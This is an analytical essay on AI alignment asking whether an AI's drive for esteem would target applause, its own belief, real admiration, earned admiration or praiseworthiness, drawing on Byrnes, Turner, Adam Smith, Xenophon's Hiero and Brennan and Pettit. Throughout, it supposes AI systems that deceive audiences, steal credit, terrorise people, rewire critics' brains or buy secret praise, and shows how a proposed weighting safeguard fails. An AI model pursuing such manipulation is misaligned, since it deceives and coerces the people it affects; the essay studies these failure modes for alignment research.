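# Whether an AI's drive for esteem would aim at real admiration or at its signs

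## What an esteem drive is and why its target is in doubt

An esteem drive is a standing motivation to be admired or well thought of by others. People have one, and an artificial intelligence might too, either because its designers built it in or because training happened to produce it. Suppose an AI with such a drive gives a talk and the audience applauds. The applause satisfies the drive, and the AI prepares its next talk with the same care. The AI may have wanted either the applause itself or the audience's good opinion, which the applause expressed.

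Applause, praise, smiles and high ratings are signals of admiration, things an observer can perceive that normally show what someone thinks. A human lecturer has few ways to get the signal without the good opinion, or the opinion without the signal, so it matters little which she wants. An AI that could frighten or deceive its audience, or fill the hall with simulated listeners, would have many ways to separate them. What it did would then depend on whether its drive was for applause, for the audience's good opinion, or for something else, such as its own belief that people admire it.

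### Reward and the desires learned from it

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for what happens, and changes so that the kind of behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. The reward function does the scoring. In an AI it is code, and programmers can write it however they like. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI alignment (the problem of giving an AI the motivations its designers intended), thinks of the brain in the same way. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, describes a human reward function that scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and has dozens of other entries, which he calls innate drives.

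An AI's desires are part of the trained system and develop from the scores it received during training. Suppose the designers of the lecturing AI connect a microphone to its reward function, so that louder clapping earns a higher score. At first the AI tries different things in front of an audience. Whenever clapping follows, training strengthens the computations that led to it. These might include a check on whether listeners look confused, a habit of ending on a joke, or a routine for guessing what the front row thinks. After a thousand talks, the AI has goals and habits built from these computations. The reward function still measures only loudness, but the AI's goals need not have anything to do with loudness.

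Alex Turner made the general point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of a system rewarded for picking up trash. He argued that the reward strengthens the system's routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away, but need not make the system value the reward itself. He concluded that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward intrinsically and above all else. The writer Gwern replied that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target, which prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. If Gwern is right about the algorithm in the lecturing AI, that AI might care about its score and treat applause as one way of raising it. On either view, the code of the reward function is not enough to tell us what the AI wants.

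A thought experiment by Byrnes illustrates how much a learned desire can differ from the intended one. A programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, hoping that it will come to value rule-following and take pride in it. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" instead, with a ruthless and deceptive undercurrent, because the programmer rewards only the rule-following she notices. This prediction comes from theory and has not been tested on a robot.

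Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix ends with means, because the people who specify them, or whose preferences a system learns them from, have beliefs about how best to get what they want. Whoever put the microphone in the lecture hall probably wanted good talks, not noise, and believed that good talks get applause.

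### What makes a desire about one thing and not another

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, which affects how one would determine what the AI wanted. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) sorts naturalistic theories by whether they take the central feature of desires to be that they lead to action, involve pleasure, or open us to reward-based learning.

Action-based theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on desire, define wanting something as being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. An AI's behavior therefore depends on its beliefs as well as its desires. An AI that wants applause will seek clapping even from people it believes are unimpressed, whereas one that wants their good opinion will lose interest in the clapping once it learns that a recording produced it. The two may behave identically as long as both believe that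 applause and good opinion go together.

A variant in the same entry holds that a desire is for whatever its function is to bring about, even if it fails to do so. This gives odd results for machines. If a designer's purpose can supply the function, then an AI built to seek real regard desires real regard, even if it spends all its time collecting applause from people who despise it. The designer could be right about the function, and the AI's behavior could still be a serious problem.

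The pleasure theory would have us look at what pleases the AI, which helps only if the AI has feelings and someone can detect them. The learning theory ties desire to reward more closely than Turner does. According to *Desire's Own Reasons*, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. This seems to favour applause as the target in the microphone case. But the target would be different if the reward system responded to the AI's *thought* of an impressed audience, and Byrnes believes that the human reward system does respond to thoughts. The action-based reading is the most useful of these for predicting what a powerful agent would do, since it already connects what an agent desires to how it would act in situations it has not yet met.

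### Why anyone would give an AI social drives

Much of the thinking about esteem drives in AI comes from work on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn as Byrnes and others think the human brain does, through model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system would build a model of the world, use it to predict where different plans lead, and favour the plans that its learned value function rates highly. The reward function would keep correcting those ratings. Byrnes locates the human reward function in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and learned concepts elsewhere, mainly in the cortex. The innate machinery therefore does not include the dictionary concept of altruism, only circuits that lead people, given a normal life, to find some altruistic acts appealing.

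*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (Byrnes, 2022) describes two possible routes to a safe AI of this kind. Designers could try to make the AI pursue a specific goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. Or they could work out which innate drives underlie human moral and social intuitions, edit them, and build the edited versions into the AI. They would then base their confidence in the AI on understanding the process that formed its goals, without knowing the goals in advance. The second route is attractive because it has a natural example, since people do sometimes turn out kind, whereas there is no natural example of an AGI that its makers control by specifying its goal.

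The later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) give the reason in more detail. In people, compassion, helpfulness and norm-following seem to grow out of innate rewards. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI with an ordinary reward function to lie and cheat with callous indifference to human welfare, and he trusts no other recipe for good motivations more. He concentrates on two rewards. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant for a person to think that a friend is feeling good. When the friend's good feeling is about that person, Byrnes calls the reward "Approval Reward."

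He wants the second because he doesn't trust the first on its own. A powerful AI that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He thinks Approval Reward pushes people the other way, through pride, self-image and respect for what others want, so he includes the wish to be well thought of in his plan as a restraint.

The evidence that human decency has this origin is stronger for the motive and its role in teaching norms than for the claim that it is innate. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, call the quest for acceptance strong and pervasive. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that from early in human history approval rewarded behaviour and disapproval punished it, and that norms spread in this way. But Byrnes, who describes the effects of Approval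 Reward in *Social drives 2* (2025), grants in the discussion of that post that some of the neuron groups his theory needs are, as far as he knows, still unknown to science. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the prevailing view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for norms, and offers an account based on cultural evolution. Her criticism applies only partly to Byrnes, since Approval Reward is a general social reward with no special machinery for rules. Still, the more human norm-following depends on culture, the less of it an AI would acquire from the reward alone.

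Byrnes warns against "slavishly copying" human instincts. They have always worked alongside a human body, a human culture and a human pace of growing up, and an AGI would have none of these in the usual form. Some instincts are also unwelcome, such as teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking. He thinks the circuits behind spite and compassion are separable, so designers could weaken spite and leave compassion intact. Status-seeking is harder to remove because, according to *Social drives 2*, the wish for prestige comes from Approval Reward, the same reward that is supposed to make an AI proud of being honest. Blame-avoidance and sycophancy come from it too. In *Two paths forward*, he acknowledges that some good and bad social drives may be impossible to separate.

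It is also hard to say what would count as an argument that such an AI is safe. If it resembled people in every respect, its designers could expect it to behave as people do. It will not, so they would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which Byrnes describes as a textbook nobody has written. He adds that a loving upbringing is no substitute, since people have tried it with wolves and chimpanzees, and someone tends to get hurt. Replying to comments on *6 reasons*, he said that he did not mean to present Approval Reward as definitely a great plan.

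### Prestige, dominance and the balance of power

In this report, an esteem drive is a drive for prestige. Prestige is regard that others give freely, usually to someone with knowledge or skill worth learning from, while dominance is rank that rests on threat. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, associate prestige with respect, admiration and a wish to be near the person, and dominance with fear and avoidance. Both bring deference, attention and influence, and one person can have both, as when an admired leader's followers give him the power to punish. Byrnes traces the two motives to separate sources. In *Social status part 2/2*, he posits a "drive to feel feared", which he thinks can be strong in some sociopaths who have little wish to be liked. People also applaud out of fear, so an AI that wanted only applause could satisfy a drive modelled on the wish for prestige by threatening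 people.

Among people of roughly equal power this seldom gets far. Zeng and colleagues review what holds would-be tyrants back in human groups. Subordinates can withhold benefits that no one can force them to provide, gang up, or leave for another band. In many hunter-gatherer societies the community answers a bully with criticism and ridicule, then ostracism, and as a last resort execution. Language lets the weak conspire, and projectile weapons make it less risky for them to kill a strong man. The review covers coercion and does not discuss whether praise is sincere, but it has an implication for praise. Where threats are risky and the audience can leave, the practical way to get steady applause is to be well thought of, so a person who wanted only applause would mostly have to behave as if they wanted the regard itself.

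The link weakens well before power becomes absolute. Powerful people often surround themselves with flunkies. Byrnes suggests this happens because they can choose their company, and because their underlings crave the approval of important people and so drift into flattery, even if they began as frank advisers. Such a boss hears a lot of praise but learns little from it about what anyone thinks.

An AI far stronger than its audience would also escape the remaining checks. It might need nothing that people could withhold, and it could defeat any coalition and follow anyone who left. In the *Notes*, Byrnes has an imaginary pessimist argue that a superintelligence that wanted human admiration would brainwash people into adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. Those fans really would admire it, so wanting people's good opinion instead of their applause does not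 by itself make such an AI safe. His imaginary optimist answers that the desire for approval also turns into pride, which need not aim at any outcome. For example, people try to be worthy of a cartoon character's respect, even though the character does not exist and so cannot be brainwashed. Byrnes comes to think that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under particular conditions.

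All of this is conditional, because nobody has shown that any existing AI has a human-like esteem drive. Large language models learn in large part by imitating people, and Byrnes grants that they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward would produce. He takes no side on whether that behaviour is sincere and stable or a brittle imitation, because he does not expect language models to scale to AGI, a forecast that may be wrong. He is more definite about agents built mainly on reinforcement learning. He says they will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. Almost all the reward functions in the research literature score what an agent does, whereas the human one, if he is right, also responds to what a person is thinking.

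## Five things a desire for admiration can aim at

Suppose an AI gives an excellent lecture. The audience follows it, recognizes that it is excellent, and admires the AI for it. They clap, and the AI believes that they admire it. A drive for admiration could aim at the clapping, at the AI's belief that it is admired, at the audience's admiration, at admiration with good grounds, or at deserving admiration. All five are present here, so we can only tell which one the drive aims at by looking at cases where some are missing.

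A desire is satisfied, as the term is used here, when what is desired is the case, whatever anyone feels about it. If a mother wants her son to be safe at sea, her desire is satisfied as long as he is safe, even if she has had no news and cannot sleep.

### The five targets

An AI with a signal-based drive wants the signals of admiration for their own sake. Clapping satisfies the drive no matter who claps or why, and silence frustrates it even when the audience is too moved to clap.

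An AI with a belief-based drive wants to believe, or to feel, that people admire it. Other people's actual opinions matter to it only if they affect that belief or feeling. Byrnes proposed a similar human drive in *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an innate "drive to feel liked / admired", in which the belief that someone admires us is itself rewarding. The belief need not be plausible, since he thinks people sometimes turn their lives upside down to impress idols who would not be impressed. Byrnes has since disowned most of that post, and he now attributes the wish to feel admired to Approval Reward. Even on the older account, what the brain rewards may differ from what the person comes to want. Someone who enjoys the thought that Tom admires her may want Tom's admiration rather than more such thoughts.

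An attitude-based drive is satisfied only if someone really admires the agent. If the audience feels indifference or contempt, neither applause nor the agent's confidence in its own popularity will satisfy the drive. *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) gives a simple model of such a desire. An observer sees an actor, A, do something and immediately thinks better or worse of him, and A cares about that opinion. The observer's attitude is "an argument in A's utility function", meaning that it directly affects how good the outcome is for A. He cares even when the observer will never recognise him again, so he wants more than a useful reputation. Larger and more discerning audiences count for more, but the model doesn't require the observer's opinion to be correct.

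An earned-esteem drive adds conditions on how the admiration came about. The admirer must know what she is admiring, and no one can have forced her to admire it or implanted the admiration in her. Admiration that fails any of these conditions does not satisfy the drive, even if it is sincere.

Someone could want admiration without having a desire that all real admiration would satisfy. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) argues that many ordinary desires work this way. In its example, Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator has gone off, so she leaves it there. She was telling the truth about wanting milk, and she would not have to take it back if someone pointed out that she wanted fresh milk, since she wants both. But people tend to act on their desires, so if any milk would satisfy hers, she would be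 disposed to drink the milk she has. Her desire must therefore be one that only some ways of drinking milk would satisfy. In the same way, an AI could truthfully say that it wanted admiration and pass up admiration that it could get by fraud.

Passing up admiration it could get by lying would not prove that the AI had an earned-esteem drive, because it might want any real admiration and have a separate aversion to lying. A case of honest error could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the audience mistakenly credits the AI with a colleague's proof, and the AI has said nothing to encourage this. An AI that only objects to telling lies could keep quiet and enjoy the admiration, while one with an earned-esteem drive would place no value on it.

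The remaining target is praiseworthiness. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, holds that people want to be the proper object of praise even if nobody praises them. Only deserving admiration satisfies this desire, whatever the audience does. It is not strictly an esteem drive, since it can be satisfied without anyone else's good opinion. It belongs with the others because it still refers to other people's judgement, in that Smith's praiseworthy man sees himself as others would if they were better informed. Smith also thinks that most people want the praise itself, and that a person often cannot tell how much each desire moved him.

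Smith noticed that a sensible person takes little pleasure in praise he has not earned, but false blame can torment him. Executioners at Toulouse broke a man named Calas on the wheel for murdering his son, though he was innocent. When a monk then urged him to confess, Calas replied, "can you yourself bring yourself to believe that I am guilty?" He knew he was innocent and still minded what the monk thought. So a person might care only about deserved praise and yet mind every bad opinion, deserved or not. Deciding what should satisfy an AI's drive for esteem therefore doesn't settle what should distress the AI.

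### Seven cases

The table shows how the five targets apply to seven cases. "Yes" means the case would satisfy someone whose drive had that target. "Open" means the description of the case does not settle whether it would.

| Case | Signals | Belief | Real attitude | Earned esteem | Praiseworthiness | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frightened courtier: he despises the king and praises him to stay alive | Yes | Only if the king is fooled | No | No | Open | The king gets the words without the good opinion. If he knows why the courtier flatters him, he does not get the belief either. |
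| False achievement: an audience admires the AI for a proof it stole | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, as far as the proof goes | The audience does think well of the AI, but only because it does not know who wrote the proof. |
| Invented audience: the AI fills the hall with simulated listeners that have no minds | Yes | Only if the AI forgets that it invented them | No | No | Open | There is clapping, but nobody in the hall has an opinion. |
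| Altered admirer: the AI rewires a critic's brain so that she adores it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Her adoration is now sincere, but the AI put it there. |
| Secret admirer: a colleague who knows the AI's work well admires it and never shows it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | The admiration is real and well founded. The AI has no sign of it. |
| Fame after death: readers discover a scholar's excellent work once she has died | Too late for her to hear | Only if she expected it | Yes, if she wanted it at any date | Yes, if she wanted it at any date | Yes | The work deserved admiration before anyone read it. |
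| Self-deluding agent: the AI edits its own memory and becomes certain that everyone adores it | No | Yes | No | No | Open | Nobody has clapped, and nobody thinks any better of the AI. |

The praiseworthiness column is often open because whether someone deserves praise depends on what they did, and several of the cases describe only how others responded. For example, a king whose court is terrified of him may still have governed well.

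Some of the answers depend on details. If the simulated listeners were elaborate enough to have minds, and the AI had designed those minds to adore it, the hall would contain real admirers, and an attitude-based drive would accept them as it would the altered critic. An AI that wanted the sound of applause in its microphones, rather than people clapping, could get that sound in the last case too, by editing its hearing along with its memory.

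*Deceived Businessman* (Weijers, 2017) presents a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan that isolates the real attitude more cleanly than the courtier example does. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, successful businesses and the respect of the community. One was completely wrong, and the community was only using him. The two lives felt exactly the same from the inside, so a drive for signals or for belief would have been equally satisfied in both, but a drive for the real attitude would have been satisfied only in the life of the man who was right.

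The answer for the secret admirer is "yes" because the AI gets what it wants, though it may not benefit from admiration it never hears about. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that people benefit from getting what they want only if they are aware of having got it, and only while they still want it. On that view, the secret admirer doesn't make the AI's life go better. The difference between getting what it wants and benefiting from it matters for predicting behaviour, because an AI might work hard for admiration that it never expected to hear about.

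Some people seem to want glory that will come only after they have died, as Kahane observes in *Importance, Fame, And Death*, where he defends fame as a genuine personal good under certain conditions. Smith describes men who threw away their lives for renown they could no longer enjoy, because they enjoyed it in imagination beforehand. A person with a belief-based drive could have been after that pleasure. But Smith adds that approval that comes too late to enjoy is not very different from approval that never comes, but would come if the world understood what we had done. A drive for praiseworthiness would be satisfied in both cases, but an earned-esteem drive would be satisfied only if the approval came. If the scholar's papers burn before anyone reads them, she won't receive the admiration she deserves.

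### A deceived admirer still admires

The contrast between an AI that wants genuine admiration and one that wants only what it can observe is too coarse. The audience that admires the AI for a stolen proof genuinely admires it, and so does the critic with the rewired brain. An attitude-based drive therefore excludes the frightened courtier and the mindless audience, but it still allows fraud and mind-altering.

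The audience for the stolen proof does admire the AI, though by mistake. They seek it out, trust its advice and defend it against critics. If they learned of the theft, they would think less of the AI, which they could do only if they had thought well of it before. Smith might seem to disagree, since he writes that the man who applauds us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person." Taken literally, that would mean the audience admires the proof's real author and the AI has no admiration at all. But in the same chapter Smith also speaks of people who "by mistake, had been led to admire" someone, and that describes the stolen proof better.

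Smith's remark is literally true in cases of mistaken identity. If a visitor mistakes the lecturing AI for a more famous system and tells it she has always admired its work, she admires the other system, though the lecturing AI receives the compliment. In the stolen proof case, the audience knows which AI it is admiring but is mistaken about what that AI did.

According to Brennan and Pettit, in *The Economy of Esteem*, there is no way to buy another person's good opinion. A bribe can get someone to say that the talk was brilliant, but not to think so. An AI with an attitude-based drive would therefore have little use for bribes. Fraud, unlike a bribe, can change the opinion itself. Brennan and Pettit say that how people present themselves helps determine how much esteem they enjoy, and an AI can present itself falsely.

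Threats usually resemble bribes in this respect, so the requirement that earned esteem be unforced matters mainly when fear eventually produces sincere devotion. After years of threats, a prisoner might come to admire his jailer sincerely, even while knowing exactly what the jailer had done. An attitude-based drive would accept this admiration, but an earned-esteem drive would not. Whether such admiration is worth having is a separate question.

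### Signals as evidence and signals as the goal

An AI cannot observe its listeners' opinions directly, so it has to infer them from what the listeners do. Statisticians call a quantity that must be inferred in this way a latent variable. An AI that wanted only the audience's real regard would therefore watch faces, read reviews and notice who left early, just as an AI that wanted applause might. A drive for esteem can aim at real regard even though the agent must rely on signals to tell whether it has succeeded.

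As with the recorded clapping, the two drives lead to different behavior when a signal stops being good evidence. If the hall's manager admits that he paid the students in the front rows to clap, an AI with an attitude-based drive will look for other evidence of how the talk went, perhaps by asking people who had nothing to gain, while an AI with a signal-based drive might ask the manager to pay people in the back rows to clap as well.

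Smith makes an argument of this form about a man who bribes all the judges in his lawsuit. Their unanimous verdict wins him the case, but he cannot take it as assurance that he was in the right. If he had wanted only that assurance, he would never have bribed them. Similarly, Smith argues, people who valued praise only as proof of their merit would never try to get it unfairly. Since even quite admirable people sometimes do, he concludes that they must also value praise to some degree for its own sake.

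The argument is limited as a general test because it gives an agent that uses praise as evidence a reason not to corrupt that evidence, but no reason not to manipulate the admiration itself. An AI that wanted real admiration, and did not care how it arose, might brainwash people into admiring it. It would still have good reason to keep its opinion surveys honest, so that it could measure how well the brainwashing was working.

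An agent can also want signals as a means to real admiration. Brennan and Pettit point out that an observer's testimony can raise a person's standing with others, especially if those others already think highly of the observer. An AI that cared only about real opinions might want a respected critic to praise it in public, because other people would hear her and come to agree. So eagerness for public praise is weak evidence that an AI wants signals for their own sake.

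Wanting admiration can also be confused with wanting to believe that one is admired. An agent acts on its beliefs, so an AI that wants real admiration will stop trying for more once it believes it has enough, but this doesn't mean that it wants the belief itself. If someone offered to change the AI's memory so that it became certain everyone loved it, an AI that wanted the belief would have good reason to accept. An AI that wanted people's admiration, and judged the offer by what it wanted now, would have no reason to accept, because it would see that nobody would admire it any more after the change than before.

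### When admiration counts as implanted, and how much an admirer must know

Rewiring a critic's brain clearly implants admiration, and letting her check a proof clearly does not. Many cases in between are harder to classify, because every admirer got her standards from somewhere, often from parents and teachers who meant her to have them. If every outside influence counted as implanting, nobody could earn admiration, but if none did, the rewired critic's admiration would count as much as anyone's.

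One workable test is whether the admirer can still change her mind for good reasons. A sceptic persuaded by the AI's proof may later find an error and think less of the AI. The rewired critic, as most people would imagine her, will adore the AI whatever she finds. The test depends on the result rather than the technique, so not all surgery fails it and not all upbringing passes. If an operation enabled the critic to follow the proof, and the proof then impressed her, she would be much like a student who had taken a course. A child whose teachers made every doubt about the AI feel shameful might have implanted admiration without any surgery.

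The test works less well when an AI shapes people's values. Suppose it educates a generation to value fast calculation above kindness or courage. Its pupils know the facts, nobody threatens them, and they would stop admiring the AI if it slowed down. But they are unlikely to ask whether speed deserves so much admiration. In Brennan and Pettit's model, the desire for esteem leads people to follow prevailing values. This restrains them only if they cannot easily change those values, and this AI has changed them to suit itself. Many people would call the pupils' admiration implanted, but it is hard to state a rule that classes it as implanted without also ruling out ordinary moral education.

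The word "informed" raises a similar difficulty. It can't require full information, since no one knows everything about anyone, and a listener can properly admire an AI's talk without having read its source code. Philosophers face a related problem when they define a person's good by what she would want under better conditions. Murphy (1999) notes that the condition they have most often imposed is better information. Admiration could likewise count as informed if it would survive the admirer's learning more. The people who admire the AI for the stolen proof would fail this test, because they would change their minds if they learned it was stolen. Admiration for a talk would normally pass, even if the admirer didn't know who had built the AI.

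But some facts can end admiration even when it was deserved. Brennan and Pettit mention the novelist Mary Ann Evans, who published as George Eliot, and they think it natural to suppose that writers like her used male names mainly to avoid prejudice. Suppose a reader loved her novels but would have thought less of them if he had learned that a woman wrote them. Evans had still earned his admiration. So the test has to be whether admiration would survive learning the facts that bear on merit, and her sex was not one of them. An AI with an earned-esteem drive would need some way of telling which facts those are, and it could not just rely on its audience's judgment, since this reader would have been wrong.

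## Whether forced, mistaken or invented admiration can satisfy the desire

An AI that got no satisfaction from forced or faked admiration would have no motive to force or fake it. Several philosophers have argued that people get little satisfaction from such admiration. If their arguments hold for anyone who wants esteem, a powerful AI with an esteem drive would have a reason of its own to leave its admirers free and well informed.

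### Praise from frightened people

In *Hiero*, Xenophon imagines a conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, who ruled Syracuse as a tyrant in the fifth century BC. Simonides supposes that a tyrant hears plenty of praise and never any abuse. Hiero replies that he gets no pleasure from people's silence when he knows they are thinking ill of him, or from their praise when he suspects flattery. Simonides later points out that everyone rises for a tyrant and makes way for him. Hiero answers that such acts "are not honours" when frightened men do them.

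One of Hiero's two complaints is that he can't tell who likes him. An ordinary man can take a kindness from someone he loves as a sign of affection, because nobody forced it. A tyrant can't, because frightened people imitate affection as well as they can, and the people who plot against tyrants are most often those who made the greatest show of loving them.

Fear can make praise useless as evidence of admiration. Suppose Hiero thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain courtier admires him. At a court where people speak freely, 90% of his admirers and 10% of everyone else would praise his new poem, so hearing the courtier praise it would raise that chance to 90%. At a frightened court everyone praises the poem, so the chance stays at 50%. Half the court may still admire him, but he can't tell from their praise which courtiers do.

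Political scientists call a modern version of this complaint the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argues that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people really worship him or only do so on command. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania seems not to have known. In December 1989, four days before his death, he spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled, and the video shows his shock when people began to jeer.

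As that example suggests, a dictator needs the information mainly to survive. Wintrobe (2001) argues that repression is not enough because every dictator feels insecure about how much support he has. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat the problem formally in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* and point out that under harsh enough repression, the opposition doesn't know how popular the dictator is either. That may help him if his opponents hesitate because they can't tell who would join them.

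A dictator who didn't care about being loved would still want to know who hated him, because they might overthrow him. An AI that nobody could overthrow would not need to know, and would want honest opinions only if it cared about them for some other reason. It might also have ways to learn what people think that no human ruler has had, such as reading everyone's private messages or scanning their brains. It could then keep people terrified and still know which of them admired it. Frightened people are hard to read, so an AI that wants to know what they think has a reason not to frighten them, but only while it has no better way to find out.

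Hiero's other complaint would remain even if he knew exactly what others felt about him. He is in love with a young man called Dailochus, and says that he wants Dailochus's favours only if they are given willingly, and that taking them by force would be more like robbery. He asks what could be more pitiful than "to kiss and to be hated." Knowing that Dailochus hated him would spoil the kiss.

The reasoning is that Hiero wants goodwill, and force can't give him that because it can produce a kiss or a bow but not the goodwill behind it. Force does usually fail to produce goodwill, although a prisoner occasionally comes to admire his jailer. But the claim that Hiero wants goodwill only describes his own tastes, and it leaves some of them out. In the same speech he says that wresting something from an unwilling enemy would be "an exquisite pleasure." So he dislikes forced favours from people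 he loves but enjoys them from people he hates. An AI might regard its audience as Hiero regards his enemies, in which case their reluctance would not put it off.

Hiero is also a character in a dialogue, and Simonides doubts his story. Simonides asks why no tyrant has ever given up tyranny if it is so miserable. Hiero answers that a tyrant could never repay everyone he has robbed or make amends for those he has killed. That may be so, but Hiero may also enjoy being bowed to more than he admits.

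Simonides then argues, more hopefully, that a ruler can win people's affection more easily than a private citizen can, because the same friendly greeting, compliment or invitation gives more pleasure when it comes from a ruler. This might be true of a powerful AI as well. If it wanted real goodwill, it could easily get a lot of it by treating people well, and threats would be a clumsy method. But that is a reason for kindness only while kindness is also the easiest method, and an AI that could alter brains might have an easier one.

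### Admirers whose opinion is worth having

According to Xenophon, the tyrant can recognise brave, wise and upright people as well as anyone, but he fears them. Once he has got rid of them, he must rely on people who are unjust, vicious or servile. If he wanted to be admired by people he could admire himself, he has removed everyone who could satisfy that desire.

In "Lordship and Bondage", from the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, Hegel holds that a self-conscious being exists as such only by being "recognized" by another. On the familiar reading, two people each demand this recognition and fight over it until one gives in and becomes the other's bondsman. The lord now has someone who acknowledges him, but because he doesn't regard the bondsman as an independent person, the acknowledgement can't confirm that he is one himself, which is what he fought for.

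Applying Hegel's chapter on the lord and bondsman to admiration requires care. Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, reports that some recent scholars think the chapter is not about social practices at all, some of whom think the lord and bondsman only illustrate a development in logical categories. Recognition also differs from admiration, since a scientist can recognise a colleague as a free and thinking person and still consider her work dreadful.

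If we apply the argument to admiration anyway, the doubtful step is that the admirer must be an equal. A pianist can enjoy applause from people who can't play a note, and parents enjoy being heroes to a four-year-old. The weaker claim that admiration is worth more from a good judge is easier to believe. Brennan and Pettit's model of esteem includes this preference and also gives extra weight to observers whom others in the field esteem.

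This preference might act as a safeguard against manipulation. Suppose an AI values each person's admiration at *q* × *a*, where *q* is the quality of her judgement and *a* is how much she admires the AI, and it tries to maximise the total over all its admirers. The admiration of a sceptical critic with a *q* of 10 and an *a* of 0.2 is worth 2. If the AI rewires her to adore it, *a* rises to 1, but she can no longer judge anything, so *q* falls to 1 and her admiration is worth only 1. The AI would do better to leave her judgement intact and try to earn more of her admiration, for example by writing a better lecture.

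The safeguard can fail by the same arithmetic. Three mindless devotees at 1 each count for more than the unaltered critic at 2, and an AI that could rewire one person could probably rewire a million. To prevent this, the AI would have to give no weight at all to admirers whose judgement it had damaged, rather than just less weight than it gives to good judges.

An AI could also change only the critic's opinion of it, leaving her learning, her wit and her severity towards everyone else intact. Her colleagues would still respect her, and by most tests she would still be a superb judge, so her adoration might be worth the full 10. Degrading admirers lowers the value of their esteem, but the AI could control them without degrading them in any way it cares about. The safeguard would work here only if being a good judge included being free to think badly of the AI.

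The AI might also overrate its admirers. Wintrobe retells a story from the Roman biographer Suetonius about the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, which he gladly accepted. When he sang after dinner and his guests applauded wildly, he announced that only the Greeks were worthy of his efforts, because "they really listen to music." Wintrobe uses the story to illustrate a ruler who can't know what people think. But if Suetonius can be believed, Nero was happy not knowing. He apparently wanted discerning listeners, and he convinced himself he had them by deciding that anyone who praised him was discerning.

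### Praise for what one has not done

Adam Smith thought unearned praise gives a sensible person little pleasure, because praise pleases us largely by confirming our own good opinion of ourselves, and praise from people who don't know the truth can't do that. He says a woman who wears make-up should be mortified by compliments on her complexion, because they remind her what people would say about her real one.

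Smith himself supplies the best counterexamples. He describes a liar who entertains the company with adventures he never had, and a coxcomb who pretends to high rank. Smith says both enjoy the applause because they see themselves as they believe their companions see them, not as they know themselves to be. He calls this vanity and weakness, and says that a wise man rejects unearned praise on every occasion. That is a criticism of people who enjoy such praise, so it can hardly show that nobody does. Smith adds that experience shows these follies are common, even though common sense would seem enough to prevent them.

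A very intelligent AI would not necessarily be like Smith's wise man. Smith's liar knows that his adventures never happened and enjoys the applause anyway. A better memory or sharper reasoning would not obviously stop him from enjoying it.

Smith also noticed that people depend on praise most where they are least sure of their own merit. A young poet can hardly be sure his poems are beautiful, so the public's verdict delights or crushes him. Racine gave up writing for the stage after a cool reception for *Phèdre*, and Smith says that poets often form cabals to promote their friends and run down their rivals. Mathematicians, by contrast, can check their proofs, and the two greatest Smith had known never seemed uneasy when the public ignored them. He thought the neglect of Newton's *Principia* had probably not disturbed Newton's peace for even a quarter of an hour. Smith was generalising from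 a few acquaintances and some hearsay, and Newton was far from tranquil when he and Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented the calculus.

Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that an AI that valued praise only as proof of merit would have less use for anyone's praise, real or faked, as it got better at assessing its own work. But Smith concluded from the case of the bribed judges that people also want praise for its own sake. If an AI had that desire, greater certainty about its own merits would not weaken it.

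### Why nobody can sell their good opinion

*The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit, 2000) explains why money can't buy esteem directly. Esteeming someone means evaluating them, and an evaluation is an involuntary response to how they seem. A reviewer can choose whether to read a novel, but once she has read it, she can't choose to think it's good.

Brennan and Pettit describe what a reviewer could sell an author instead of admiration itself. She could give his work favourable attention by reading the novels he is proud of and skipping the ones he wrote at nineteen. She could recommend him to others, whether or not she meant it, or share some of her prestige by inviting him into her circle. Any of these might lead people to admire him sincerely. None works well if the payment is known, because everyone would doubt the reviewer's sincerity. If the payment stays secret, Brennan and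 Pettit grant that the exchange can succeed, however cynical it is. An AI that could pay people secretly could therefore win a good deal of real admiration by buying recommendations.

The argument has a larger gap if we try to use it as a protection. It shows that the reviewer can't produce her own esteem at will, but someone else might be able to produce it in her, just as an optician can use drops to widen pupils that nobody can widen by deciding to. Brennan and Pettit themselves compare people to mechanisms that give off esteem "in a reflex, involuntary fashion." An AI that understood the mechanism well enough could trigger it, and the reviewer could not withhold her esteem by an act of will, just as she could not sell it.

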